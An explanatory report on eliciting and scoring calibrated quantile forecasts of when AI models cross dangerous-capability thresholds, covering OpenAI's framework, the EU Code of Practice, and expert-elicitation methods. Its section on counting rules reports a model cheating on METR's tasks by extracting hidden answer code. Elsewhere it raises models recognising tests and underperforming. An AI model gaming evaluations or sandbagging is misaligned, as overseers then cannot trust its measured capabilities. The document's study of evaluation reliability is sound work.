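# Eliciting calibrated quantile estimates of when AI models cross dangerous-capability thresholds

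## Thresholds, evaluators, quantiles and calibration

A dangerous-capability threshold is a stated level of ability to cause or enable serious harm at which an AI developer or a regulator requires stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Safeguards take time to build and test, so developers and regulators want to know how long they have before a model reaches the next threshold. Nobody can predict the exact day, but the people who test models can give dates with probabilities, such as a date by which they think there is a 10% chance that a model will have reached the threshold. Statisticians call such a date a quantile, and they call the process of getting it from experts elicitation. Engineers and risk analysts have long used elicitation, but its use for AI thresholds is recent. A European code of practice now commits the developers who sign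 it to producing estimates of this general kind.

### Thresholds and crossings

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of several kinds of danger. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High when it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The model's help is compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, so a model that only repeats what a good search engine turned up that year does not reach High. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post that reproduces the full wording, objects that it doesn't specify whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them.

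For cyber attacks, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to running operations at scale. It could do so by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. Critical is the higher threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a Critical model as one that, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws and work out how to use them to attack a wide range of well-defended systems, without step-by-step human direction.

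OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends the level and type of safeguards. The difference matters for planning around a forecast because OpenAI can delay a High model's release while engineers finish the safeguards, but a Critical model needs them immediately.

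A crossing is the first time a model meets the threshold as the question defines it. OpenAI designated its model Astra as Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September 2026, the first of its models at that level. Astra presumably had the ability before OpenAI finished the tests that established it, so a forecaster needs to know whether the question counts the date of the ability or the date of the designation. The threshold can also change. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company was rewriting its whole safety framework. An estimate of when a model will cross a threshold in the 2025 version is of little use for predicting when one will cross a threshold that OpenAI has since redefined.

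### Evaluators

An evaluator is a person or organization, inside or outside the developer, that tests AI models and judges their capabilities. The developer's own staff see a model first and know what the company will train next. Contractors do specific jobs for the developer, such as writing a virology test or trying to break a model's safeguards. Non-profit testers such as METR examine models from several developers.

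Governments have evaluators too. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) lists Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US as members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which public institutes coordinate their testing methods. The AI Office, the European Commission's body for supervising general-purpose AI, was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests of AI agents in the network's third joint exercise (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025).

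Forecasters brought in by a developer or regulator also count as evaluators here, even if they have never tested a model. They know how often confident predictions fail and how to express a judgment as a probability, but they usually lack the developer's internal results. Some of these forecasters are now AI models. Several frontier models make weekly estimates of the probability of catastrophic events for the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The institute also asks the models how the risks would change if AI capabilities advanced faster or slower than expected. It reports that the best models approach the accuracy of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, on its ForecastBench test. AIRO's questions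 are about catastrophes, not threshold crossings, but AI models could estimate threshold dates in the same way.

An evaluator's knowledge depends heavily on access. An outside tester who gets a finished model for two weeks can judge that model but has little basis for forecasting when the next one will cross a threshold. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of November 2026 describes embedded evaluation, in which independent outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. These evaluators could see training plans and early results, which provide most of the information needed to forecast a crossing well.

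Access of that kind makes independence harder to keep, and an evaluator with a stake in the answer may bias an estimate of when a model will cross a threshold as easily as a test result. The AI Office has been developing a system to score external evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and put a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* states the aim of having evaluators who have the right expertise and are free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.

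### Quantiles

A quantile is the value that an uncertain quantity has a given probability of falling below. For a crossing date, the evaluator sees a 10% chance that the crossing comes before the 10% quantile, an equal chance that it comes before or after the 50% quantile, or median, and a 10% chance that it comes after the 90% quantile.

Take an evaluator who thinks the crossing equally likely at any moment in the next 20 months. The probability that it happens within $t$ months is then

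$$F(t) = \frac{t}{20}, \qquad 0 \le t \le 20,$$

and the quantile at probability $p$ is the $t$ at which $F(t) = p$, which is $20p$ months. The 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles are therefore 2, 10 and 18 months. This belief leaves no room for a crossing after month 20, or for none at all. That makes the arithmetic easy, and it is also the least realistic thing about the example.

A single date doesn't tell a developer whether it can safely delay building safeguards. Suppose the safeguards that the threshold requires take four months to build, and the evaluator, asked for one date, naturally answers "ten months", six months more than the developer needs. The evaluator still sees a 20% chance that the crossing happens before the safeguards are ready if the developer starts today, and a 40% chance if it waits four months and finishes at month 8. A second evaluator, who is sure that the crossing will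 come between months 8 and 12 and thinks every moment in that window equally likely, would also answer "ten months", but under this forecast the developer can wait the four months at no risk.

The first evaluator's quantiles are 2, 10 and 18 months and the second's are 8.4, 10 and 11.6, so the difference between their beliefs is clear. The quantiles don't give the whole belief, though. A developer who has only the first evaluator's three numbers knows that the chance of a crossing within four months is between 10% and 50%, and has to interpolate to get closer. (Linear interpolation gives 20%, which is exact here only because this evaluator's cumulative probability rises in a straight line.) But the 10% quantile alone shows that starting in four months' time would be risky.

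Public statements about thresholds often give no date or probability. In early August 2026, less than four weeks before it designated Astra as Critical, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in the model. An evaluator who put the chance at 3% could have made that statement, and so could one who put it at 70%. The first evaluator's 10% quantile for the crossing date would still be in the future, while the second's median would already have passed. Readers could not tell from the announcement which estimate was closer to OpenAI's.

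The phrase is useful as a trigger for safeguards. Several developers released models with heightened safeguards in 2025 after their tests could not exclude meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons, according to the press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. A developer who waited for proof would have released the same models without that protection, so it was more cautious to act without it. This approach works for a model that already exists and can be tested. It doesn't help a developer decide in March how many security engineers to hire by December, or help a regulator predict whether a rule will arrive before the models it covers.

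### Calibration and sharpness

Quantile dates are only worth planning around if they are calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If an evaluator is well calibrated, crossings happen before their 10% quantiles about 10% of the time, before their medians about half the time and before their 90% quantiles about 90% of the time. If crossings come before the 10% quantiles in 30% of cases, the evaluator's warnings have been too late. If crossings almost never come that early, the evaluator has been too alarmed or has deliberately chosen early dates for safety.

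Calibration is a property of a series of estimates, so a single crossing can't show whether an evaluator is calibrated. If the crossing in the running example comes in month 1, the evaluator may have been wrong, or this may be the one case in ten that should fall below a 10% quantile. Even a fairly long series is weak evidence. Across 20 questions, a perfectly calibrated evaluator expects two outcomes below the 10% quantile but has about a 12% chance of seeing none ($0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$). An evaluator whose stated 10% quantiles are really 20% quantiles will still see two or fewer about one time in five, and so will look calibrated. These figures assume that the questions are independent. Threshold questions mostly aren't, because one unexpectedly strong training method could bring forward the crossings in biology, cyber and every other domain together. Twenty such questions may provide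 no more information than a handful of unrelated ones.

Calibration is not enough either. Suppose an evaluator gives 10% quantiles for the dates of 100 threshold crossings, none of which has happened yet and all of which will happen before 2500. The evaluator answers 2500 for ten of them and yesterday for the other ninety. Ten of the 100 crossings then come before the stated date, so the estimates are perfectly calibrated, but none of them is usable.

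Calibration does not measure sharpness, which is how narrow an estimate's range is. In the running example, the range from the 10% to the 90% quantile spans 16 months and should contain the crossing 80% of the time. A colleague who has seen results from a half-finished training run might honestly give a five-month range with the same 80% chance. Both could be equally well calibrated over many questions, but the colleague's estimates would be more useful to a developer. A narrower range is only better when the evaluator's knowledge supports it. An evaluator who cuts the range from 16 months to five to sound more expert makes the estimate worse, and nobody can tell from the estimate alone. A score that rewards both calibration and sharpness can reveal this over time.

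### The European forecasting measure

In the European Union, developers have a formal reason to produce estimates like these. The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable models on the market. Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose Safety and Security chapter describes how a provider can meet those duties. The Code is voluntary, but the European Commission and the EU's AI Board have confirmed it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance (Future of Life Institute, *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*).

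Each signatory writes a safety framework that divides the systemic risks into tiers and describes the safeguards it would need at each tier. For every risk with tiers, Measure 1.1(2)(c) requires the framework to include "estimates of timelines when Signatories reasonably foresee" having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. The estimates "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions" and may take into account "aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers". The signatory must justify the estimates and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind them.

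Three quantiles would meet this description well, but so would much weaker answers. The word "may" lets the signatory choose the form. A range such as "six to eighteen months" fits the text even with no probability attached, and a regulator could not tell whether the developer expected such ranges to be wrong 5% of the time or 50%. "Reasonably foresee" doesn't specify a probability either, so a cautious company could read it as the date by which there is a 10% chance that the crossing has happened, and a less cautious one could read it as the median. In the running example, those dates are eight months apart.

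Under the Code, signatories reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months after they place a model on the market, and sooner if they have reason to think the framework has become inadequate. They give the AI Office unredacted access to each new version within five business days. Over several years, the Office could build up a series of dated estimates from each company and use them to check calibration, though Measure 1.1(2)(c) contains no such check. Under a recital to the Code, the AI Office will understand information about future developments as subject to change. This protects companies that revise an honest estimate, but also companies that never took the estimate seriously.

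The Signatory Taskforce, where the signing companies and the AI Office discuss how to carry out the Code, took up aggregate forecasts at its meeting on 27 March 2026. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the 17 July meeting instead covered the monitoring of models after release, the clauses that let a company go ahead because a competitor has released something unsafe, and copyright.

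The measure's wording makes a joint forecast difficult because each signatory defines its own tiers and estimates when it will pass the highest one its models have reached. If one company's best model has reached the second of four tiers and another's the third, their dates refer to different events, and the average of those dates doesn't estimate when any one event will happen. A company whose model has already reached its top tier has no tier left to forecast until it defines a higher one. Before companies can combine their estimates, they have to agree on one threshold and on what would count as crossing it.

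## Turning a capability threshold into a question that can be scored

A policy might require stronger safeguards once a model can "substantially assist novices" in making a biological weapon. Two evaluators could agree about everything the model does and still disagree about whether it has crossed this threshold, because one would call a 10% improvement in a novice's chances substantial and the other would require them to triple. If both then forecast the crossing date, their quantiles will differ partly because they interpret the wording differently, and nobody will be able to score either forecast afterwards. The question writer therefore has to define "substantially assist" before asking for forecasts.

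### From policy wording to a question

"Assist" implies a comparison, so the obvious test is a trial in which some novices work with the model and others without it. The organisers would use harmless laboratory tasks in place of dangerous ones and record the share of each group that completes them. To match OpenAI's 2021 baseline, the group without the model would get internet search but no AI-written answers.

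The question needs a number in place of "substantially". It could require that the model at least double the share of novices who succeed. A ratio alone would count a rise from 0.01% to 0.02%, so the question also needs a minimum success rate, such as 20% among novices who have the model.

The question must also specify how to treat sampling error. If 10 of 50 novices succeed without the model and 20 of 50 succeed with it, the observed ratio is exactly 2, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.0 to 3.8. The model passes if only the observed ratio counts, but fails if the whole interval must lie above 2. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes trials in which Anthropic had set a pass mark of 2 in advance and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97. Anthropic gave no confidence interval, so readers can't tell whether the model really fell short.

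Testing conditions come next: whether the model still refuses dangerous requests, what tools it has, how long the novices get and how many take part. Finally the question needs a closing date and a named body whose published finding settles it. The result might read:

> On what date will the named institute first publish a qualifying trial? A trial qualifies if it includes at least 200 novices and a model with its refusals removed at least doubles the share who complete the fixed set of laboratory tasks and raises that share to 20% or more. The question closes on 31 December 2028.

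A checklist helps to find what a question still lacks. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes using AI models' forecasts to trigger regulation and wants each forecast to be as precise as a prediction-market contract. His first technical appendix lists five components: the circumstances in which the forecast applies, the outcome and its severity, the deadline, the places or people covered, and the model's causal role. His example assumes that OpenAI releases a future model, GPT-7, to the public before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The forecast is the probability that an AI-assisted biological incident then kills at least a million people anywhere in the world by 1 June 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a necessary or substantial cause.

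The novice question has an outcome, a deadline, and a comparison group to establish causation. It doesn't yet specify whose models count, or whether forecasters should assume that developers will continue with their current plans. If a regulator might halt training next year, that assumption could move the upper quantiles by years.

Abaluck's list omits testing conditions and a resolving body. His own example badly needs a resolving body, because "necessary" and "substantial" are different standards of causation and investigators might take years to decide whether either applied.

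### A shared cyber threshold

Anterola and colleagues want developers to adopt common minimum thresholds, measured in the same way, and their proposal for cyber attacks is almost a question that can be scored. Testers measure how often a model completes all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network. Each attempt gets 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and the testers set the software around the model and the number of attempts in advance. Success keeps rising with the token budget, so a model that fails every attempt at 100 million might succeed with more.

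A model passes if its completion rate is distinguishable from zero, which Anterola and colleagues test by requiring the lower end of an exact confidence interval to exceed zero. A single success is enough to meet this requirement, although it was meant to prevent one lucky attempt from deciding the result. After one success in ten attempts, for example, the lower end is about 0.25%. The number of attempts therefore affects how high a completion rate a model needs to be likely to pass. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 40% chance of passing in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty.

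Even so, a shared test would have avoided an inconsistency in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated attack in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI classified it as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. Under a forecast question based on company designations, only GPT-5.5 would have counted as crossing a threshold, even though it did worse on the test.

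Biological thresholds are harder to turn into questions that can be scored. The same paper found no biological test that still has room for higher scores, has been checked across companies and covers the whole path to an attack. It describes what a common threshold would look like but doesn't claim that anyone could apply it today. The novice question above has the same problem, because someone has to fund and run a trial to answer it.

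### Four targets

Evaluators who discuss "when the models get dangerous" may be estimating four different things.

| Target | Example | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Date of crossing | When will a model first meet the pass mark in the novice trial? | Quantiles |
| Test score on a fixed date | What will be the best published score on a given virology test on 31 December 2027? | Quantiles |
| State of today's model | Does the developer's newest model already meet the threshold? | One probability |
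| Harm | Will an AI-assisted attack kill more than 50 people before 2029? | One probability, then quantiles for the size of the harm if it happens |

Dates and scores are quantities, so quantiles suit them. Date questions are complicated by the chance that the crossing never happens. A score question resolves on schedule, so a regulator can use it to check calibration within months.

Quantiles are nearly useless for a yes-or-no fact. An evaluator who sees a 30% chance that today's model is over the threshold and one who sees a 45% chance would both have to give "no" as the 10% and 50% quantiles and "yes" as the 90% quantile. Asking for a probability distinguishes the two. That probability also constrains the evaluator's forecast of the crossing date. If it is 15%, the 10% quantile for the date must lie in the past.

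Forecasts of harm have a similar problem because serious incidents are rare. If an evaluator puts the chance of an attack at 1%, the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles for the number of deaths are all zero.

Harm also depends on who can use the model. In an illustrative calculation, Anterola and colleagues estimated that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in cyber harm. To bring that below $1 billion, the developer would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of the public level. They chose most of the inputs themselves, so the dollar figures deserve little weight, but the model's ability is the same at both levels of access. So an evaluator could be almost certain that GPT-7 will cross a biological threshold and still give Abaluck's million-death incident a very low probability.

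### Real and recorded crossings

A question resolves on the date a crossing is recorded, which is usually later than the date it happened. One cause is weak capability elicitation, because a test shows only the minimum a model can do, and a better method may get more out of it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a test in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a class of software flaws. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% when it could try several times. If the pass mark had been 50%, the crossing would have been recorded at the second test, although the model hadn't changed.

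Infrequent testing adds to the delay. If an institute tests every three months and the crossing is equally likely at any point between tests, the next test comes six weeks after the crossing on average. Then the developer or institute has to announce the result.

Some measures show a change only after a delay. Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold for automated AI research at which AI progress runs at least five times faster than its earlier trend for at least three months. They measure progress with an index that combines many benchmarks. Mythos Preview scored 16 points above the model that Anthropic had released 134 days earlier. Over the baseline period, Anthropic's models had taken 357 days to gain 16 points, so progress was about 2.7 times faster than the trend, well below the fivefold threshold. But Anthropic made those gains before it had Mythos Preview to help with research,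 so any acceleration the model causes will appear only in the scores of later models.

When a developer classifies a model as a precaution, the recorded date of crossing a threshold can be too early. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High capability in biology while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold. If GPT-5 did not meet the threshold, any forecasting question that resolved on OpenAI's decision resolved too early.

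The delay matters for planning. If recorded crossings come three months after real ones in the running example, the quantiles for the recorded date are 5, 13 and 21 months instead of 2, 10 and 18. A developer who needs four months to build safeguards might see a 10% quantile of five months and relax, although the chance of a real crossing before they are ready is 20%. The developer should also ask for an estimate of the delay, which testers can check later by running improved methods on older models.

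### Which statement about Astra could resolve a forecast?

OpenAI described Astra's cyber abilities in three ways within four weeks. Its 7 August announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), used the phrase "cannot rule out" and was based on tests from the previous few days. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. OpenAI made the designation on 1 September.

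Only the designation could resolve a question about when OpenAI would first judge that a model met the Critical threshold. The 7 August statement could resolve a different question, about when OpenAI would first be unable to exclude that level. The second question is worth asking because OpenAI acted on the statement by tightening security and pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls. If an evaluator had given 20 August as the 90% quantile for both questions, the statement would have come before that date and the designation after it.

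If the designation was right and the model changed little during August, Astra had the ability by the early tests, and the recorded date is about four weeks late.

OpenAI also interpreted its own definition when it made the designation. The full definition refers to flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and also covers a model that can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given a high-level goal. As evidence, OpenAI reported a perfect score on a public benchmark that Astra might have seen in training, strong results on 20 more recent flaws in one browser engine, and successful attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. These results are impressive, but a strict outside judge might not count them as "many" systems and could have left the question unresolved.

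A question can be resolved by the developer's announcement, which is quick and clear but lets the developer determine the answer. It can also be resolved by a panel appointed to apply the threshold's wording, which takes longer. Either way, the question should name the version of the framework, because OpenAI was already rewriting its framework before it designated Astra.

### Proxy tests

Testers usually measure a proxy, a safer or cheaper task that stands in for the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that failure on a proxy is reassuring only if a model must be able to do the proxy task to do the dangerous one. A pass proves that a model has crossed the threshold only if anything that can do the proxy task can also do the dangerous one. Few proxies meet either condition, and almost none meet both.

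Virology shows how a model can pass a proxy without crossing the threshold. Leading models score about 52% on a test of practical virology knowledge on which experts average about 22%. Yet Anterola and colleagues judge that the measured help across the whole path to a biological attack remains low and uncertain. An attacker has to succeed at every stage, so the overall chance is a product of the chances at each stage:

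$$P_{\text{success}} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k$$

Suppose that a novice has a 50% chance of getting the planning right, a 2% chance with the laboratory work and a 10% chance with delivery. The overall chance of success is 0.1%. If a model makes the planning certain to succeed, the overall chance rises to 0.2%. This meets a pass mark of "at least double", but the novice still almost always fails, so the question above also has a minimum.

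A model can also cross the threshold and fail the proxy. It may reach the dangerous result by a route the testers didn't think of, or it may recognise a test and underperform. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's biological trials, and Anterola and colleagues can't say whether the drop reflects noise, the model's awareness of the test or a real loss of ability.

### When the counting rule decides the answer

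Even a well-specified test can give very different answers. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human needs. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

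METR (2026) reported three results from the same data:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The question "Will any public model reach a time horizon of 40 hours by the end of June?" would have resolved "no" under the standard method and "yes" under the other two. If time horizons double every four months, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours equals about 18 months of progress. That is longer than the 16 months between the 10% and 90% quantiles in the running example, so an evaluator could forecast the technology perfectly and still miss because of the rule for handling cheating.

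METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. A question writer could require METR to call a result reliable before it counts, but the test may no longer be able to measure the most capable models, and the question would then stay open just as the answer became urgent. It is safer to name the counting rule in advance and ask for separate quantiles under a second rule. A large gap between an evaluator's two sets of dates is a useful warning to the developer about the test.

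### Do precise questions miss the danger?

Critics can object that this approach is precise only about what testers already know how to measure, and they can cite a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist in support. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, where a lower score means better predictions. By 30 November, OpenAI's leaders were proposing to use perplexity alongside other evaluations to set industry-wide limits, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

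The question "When will a model first score below 0.70 on OpenAI's main evaluation set?" is precise, but it doesn't specify what the model will be able to do. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8 on OpenAI's logarithmic scale. Pachocki expects more between 0.68 and 0.70, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. The perplexity score can also miss progress. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that, according to Microsoft's AI chief, different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable.

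Asking several linked questions is better than making the wording vaguer, which would lead evaluators to forecast different events again. Anterola and colleagues do this for cyber attacks, with separate levels for finding flaws and for carrying out a complete intrusion, which a single question about "dangerous cyber ability" would not distinguish. Automated systems have already found 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws in open-source software, which meets the first level but not the second.

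Evaluators can also estimate how far a proxy is likely to miss the danger. Let $A$ be a pass on the proxy by the deadline and $C$ a finding by an expert panel that a model meets the threshold as written. Then

$$P(C) = P(C \mid A)\,P(A) + P(C \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

Suppose an evaluator gives the model a 60% chance of passing the proxy test, a 50% chance of crossing the threshold if it passes, and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The evaluator should then put the chance of crossing at $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.05 \times 0.4 = 32\%$. Evaluators answer the critics with the 5% figure, which is the chance that a model that fails the proxy has still crossed the threshold. If they put it at 25%, the proxy gives poor warning and the developer should look for another test before relying on it.

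This still leaves dangers that nobody has listed. One more question can cover some of them: what is the probability that, before 2028, a developer strengthens a model's safeguards because of an ability that none of the listed tests measured? A high probability would be a reason to spend more on looking for new threats and less on refining existing tests, though it wouldn't identify the ability.

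## Drawing quantiles from evaluators and combining them

Evaluators can give poor quantiles even when they agree on exactly what a question means. People asked for a range they are 80% sure of usually give one that is far too narrow, and AI models do the same. Better ways of asking reduce this error, and testing evaluators on questions with known answers shows how much remains.

### Why ranges are too narrow

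Psychologists usually study this with general-knowledge questions, because they can check the answers at once. In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, Soll and Klayman (2004) asked people for figures such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. Some participants gave an 80% range in a single step, and their ranges contained the right answer only 39% of the time. Others first gave a low value that they were 90% sure was below the answer, then a high value that they were 90% sure was above it. This also produces an 80% range, since it leaves a 10% chance of missing on each side, but these ranges contained the right answer 57% of the time.

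Part of the shortfall comes from inconsistency, because a person whose ranges vary in width loses more hits on the narrow ones than they gain on the wide ones. According to Soll and Klayman, the main cause is that people systematically give ranges too narrow for what they know, sometimes only 40% as wide as they should be. If a belief is bell-shaped, cutting the 80% range to 40% of its proper width lowers the hit rate to 39%.

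*Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) reports that Soll and Klayman compared the benefit of separate questions to that of considering the opposite of one's first view. An evaluator asked for an early date thinks about what could speed things up, and then has to think about delays when asked for a late one. An evaluator asked for a single range can easily start from a best guess and add a bit on each side.

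In the running example, the evaluator's knowledge supports an 80% range of 2 to 18 months. If the evaluator instead gave a range 40% as wide, it would be 6.8 to 13.2 months. A developer who needs four months to build safeguards would see a 10% quantile of 6.8 months and conclude that they could wait to start, even though the chance of a crossing in the first four months is 20%.

Expertise doesn't fix overconfidence. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked IT professionals and students at a Californian university about the IT industry and about that university, so each group knew one subject well. On the subject they knew, people's ranges were centred closer to the right answers, which raised the hit rate, but were also narrower, which lowered it by about as much. A developer's staff may therefore give more informative dates than outsiders without being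 any better calibrated.

### Asking in steps and revising after discussion

One remedy is to let the evaluator choose the confidence level. The questioner asks for the lowest realistic value, the highest realistic value and a best guess, then asks how confident the evaluator is that the truth lies between the two limits. The post *How To Survey Confidence* quotes the abstract of a study that tried this with experts. The experts' 80% ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time, which is still overconfident but much better than in earlier studies.

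The analyst then has to convert the answers to a common confidence level. Suppose an evaluator gives a range of 6 to 16 months, with a best guess of 10 and 60% confidence. The simplest conversion to an 80% range multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60, which gives 4.7 to 18 months. If the belief is bell-shaped, the factor should be 1.52, which gives 3.9 to 19.1 months. The developer who needs four months would feel safe with a 10% quantile of 4.7 months but not with one of 3.9. Since the evaluator chose neither number, it is better to go back and ask for the 10% quantile.

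The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) uses a group of evaluators. Each one studies the evidence and answers privately. A facilitator then shows the group all the answers without names, and the evaluators discuss their reasons and how they interpreted the question. Afterward, each evaluator privately gives a revised estimate, and the facilitator combines them, so the group doesn't have to agree. Answering privately first stops evaluators from anchoring on the most senior person's number, and revising privately lets them disagree with that person without saying so in public. Discussion is particularly useful for thresholds because it can reveal that one evaluator was estimating when a model would have the ability and another when it would be announced.

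IDEA is a variant of the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. In a Delphi study, experts usually see only an anonymous written summary of each other's views between rounds. A three-round study usually takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026). If the 10% quantile is two months away, the model may cross the threshold before the study produces an estimate.

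SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, uses IDEA to estimate harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) breaks an attack scenario into the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success at each step and the damage. Experts give a most likely value and a confidence interval for each of these. Analysts fit a distribution to each answer, then repeatedly draw random values from all the distributions to get a distribution for the total harm.

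To estimate how much a model adds to risk, experts assume it has reached a given level on a benchmark. In one exercise that Lorenz and Fritz describe, cybersecurity experts saw a task from the hacking benchmark Cybench and assumed it was the hardest one the model could solve. They then estimated an attacker's chance of developing working malware with the model's help. Without AI help, the chance was 25%. Repeating this for five tasks of increasing difficulty gave a rough conversion from benchmark results to risk. A questioner could ask for threshold dates in the same way, for example, "If a model solves this task by June, when will a model first pass the novice trial?"

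Anyone who borrows the SaferAI format for dates should replace the most likely value with the median. Beliefs about dates often have a long tail of late outcomes, which puts the most likely date well before the median. For a lognormal belief (one that is bell-shaped in the logarithm of time), the median could be ten months away and the most likely date just over five months away. Companies that have signed the European code have no agreed standard to follow instead. The code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports no consensus on what that is.

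### Quantiles or bins

A questioner can ask evaluators for the dates that match fixed probabilities (the quantile format) or for the probabilities of fixed date ranges (the bin format). In the bin format, the evaluator divides 100% among ranges such as "within 4 months" and "4 to 8 months". Zhu, Petrov and colleagues compared the two formats in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, with 1,147 participants and 36 questions, each asked both ways. One question was about the closing value of the US dollar in roubles on 31 May 2024. In the quantile format, participants gave the values at 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%. In the bin format, they gave probabilities for five ranges, from "less than 80" to "greater than or equal to 95".

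Zhu and colleagues wanted to know which format better identifies skilled forecasters. If skill is real and the format measures it, a person who does well on some questions should also do well on others.

| Measure | Quantiles | Bins |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency within sets of six questions (Cronbach's alpha, where 1 is perfect) | 0.54 to 0.76 | 0.06 to 0.56 |
| Correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and last forecasting surveys | 0.58 | 0.26 |
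| Share of the variation in accuracy in those two surveys that accuracy in the three surveys between them explains | 66% | 17% |

This is a large advantage for quantiles, especially since threshold questions resolve rarely and a regulator may have only a few results by which to judge an evaluator. Simulations by Zhu and colleagues suggest the advantage arises because bin scores bunch together when the outcome is about what people expected, and because only poor forecasters who put extreme probabilities on unlikely bins can get a perfect score when the outcome is a surprise. But Zhu and colleagues used a different scoring rule for each format (the S-score for quantiles), so some of the difference may come from the rules. The participants were also members of the public recruited online, not people who test AI models.

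Bins may still produce wider ranges that better reflect evaluators' uncertainty. In an experiment in Haran's dissertation, the same people answered in three formats: probabilities for bins that covered every possible value, 90% ranges, and 5% and 95% quantiles. The ranges Haran calculated from the bins contained the true value significantly more often than those from the other two formats. An evaluator who has to assign a probability to "after 18 months" can't ignore that possibility. Bins can also include "not before the question closes", which has no natural place among quantiles.

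A regulator who wants to identify good evaluators should therefore ask for quantiles. A developer who already trusts its evaluators but worries about narrow ranges has reason to ask for both quantiles and probabilities for time intervals, and compare them. The evaluator in the running example would put 20% on the first four months and 20% on the next four. If they also give a 10% quantile of six months, the two answers conflict, and the questioner should ask which one they believe.

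### Incoherent answers

Zhu and colleagues saw errors and signs of misunderstanding more often with the quantile format than with bins. Some participants gave five numbers that did not increase from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile. Some of these answers were in exactly reverse order, perhaps because the participants read "a 5% chance that the outcome is this or less" as "this or more". Others rose and then fell like a bell curve, as if the participants were drawing the shape of their belief instead of giving values of the quantity.

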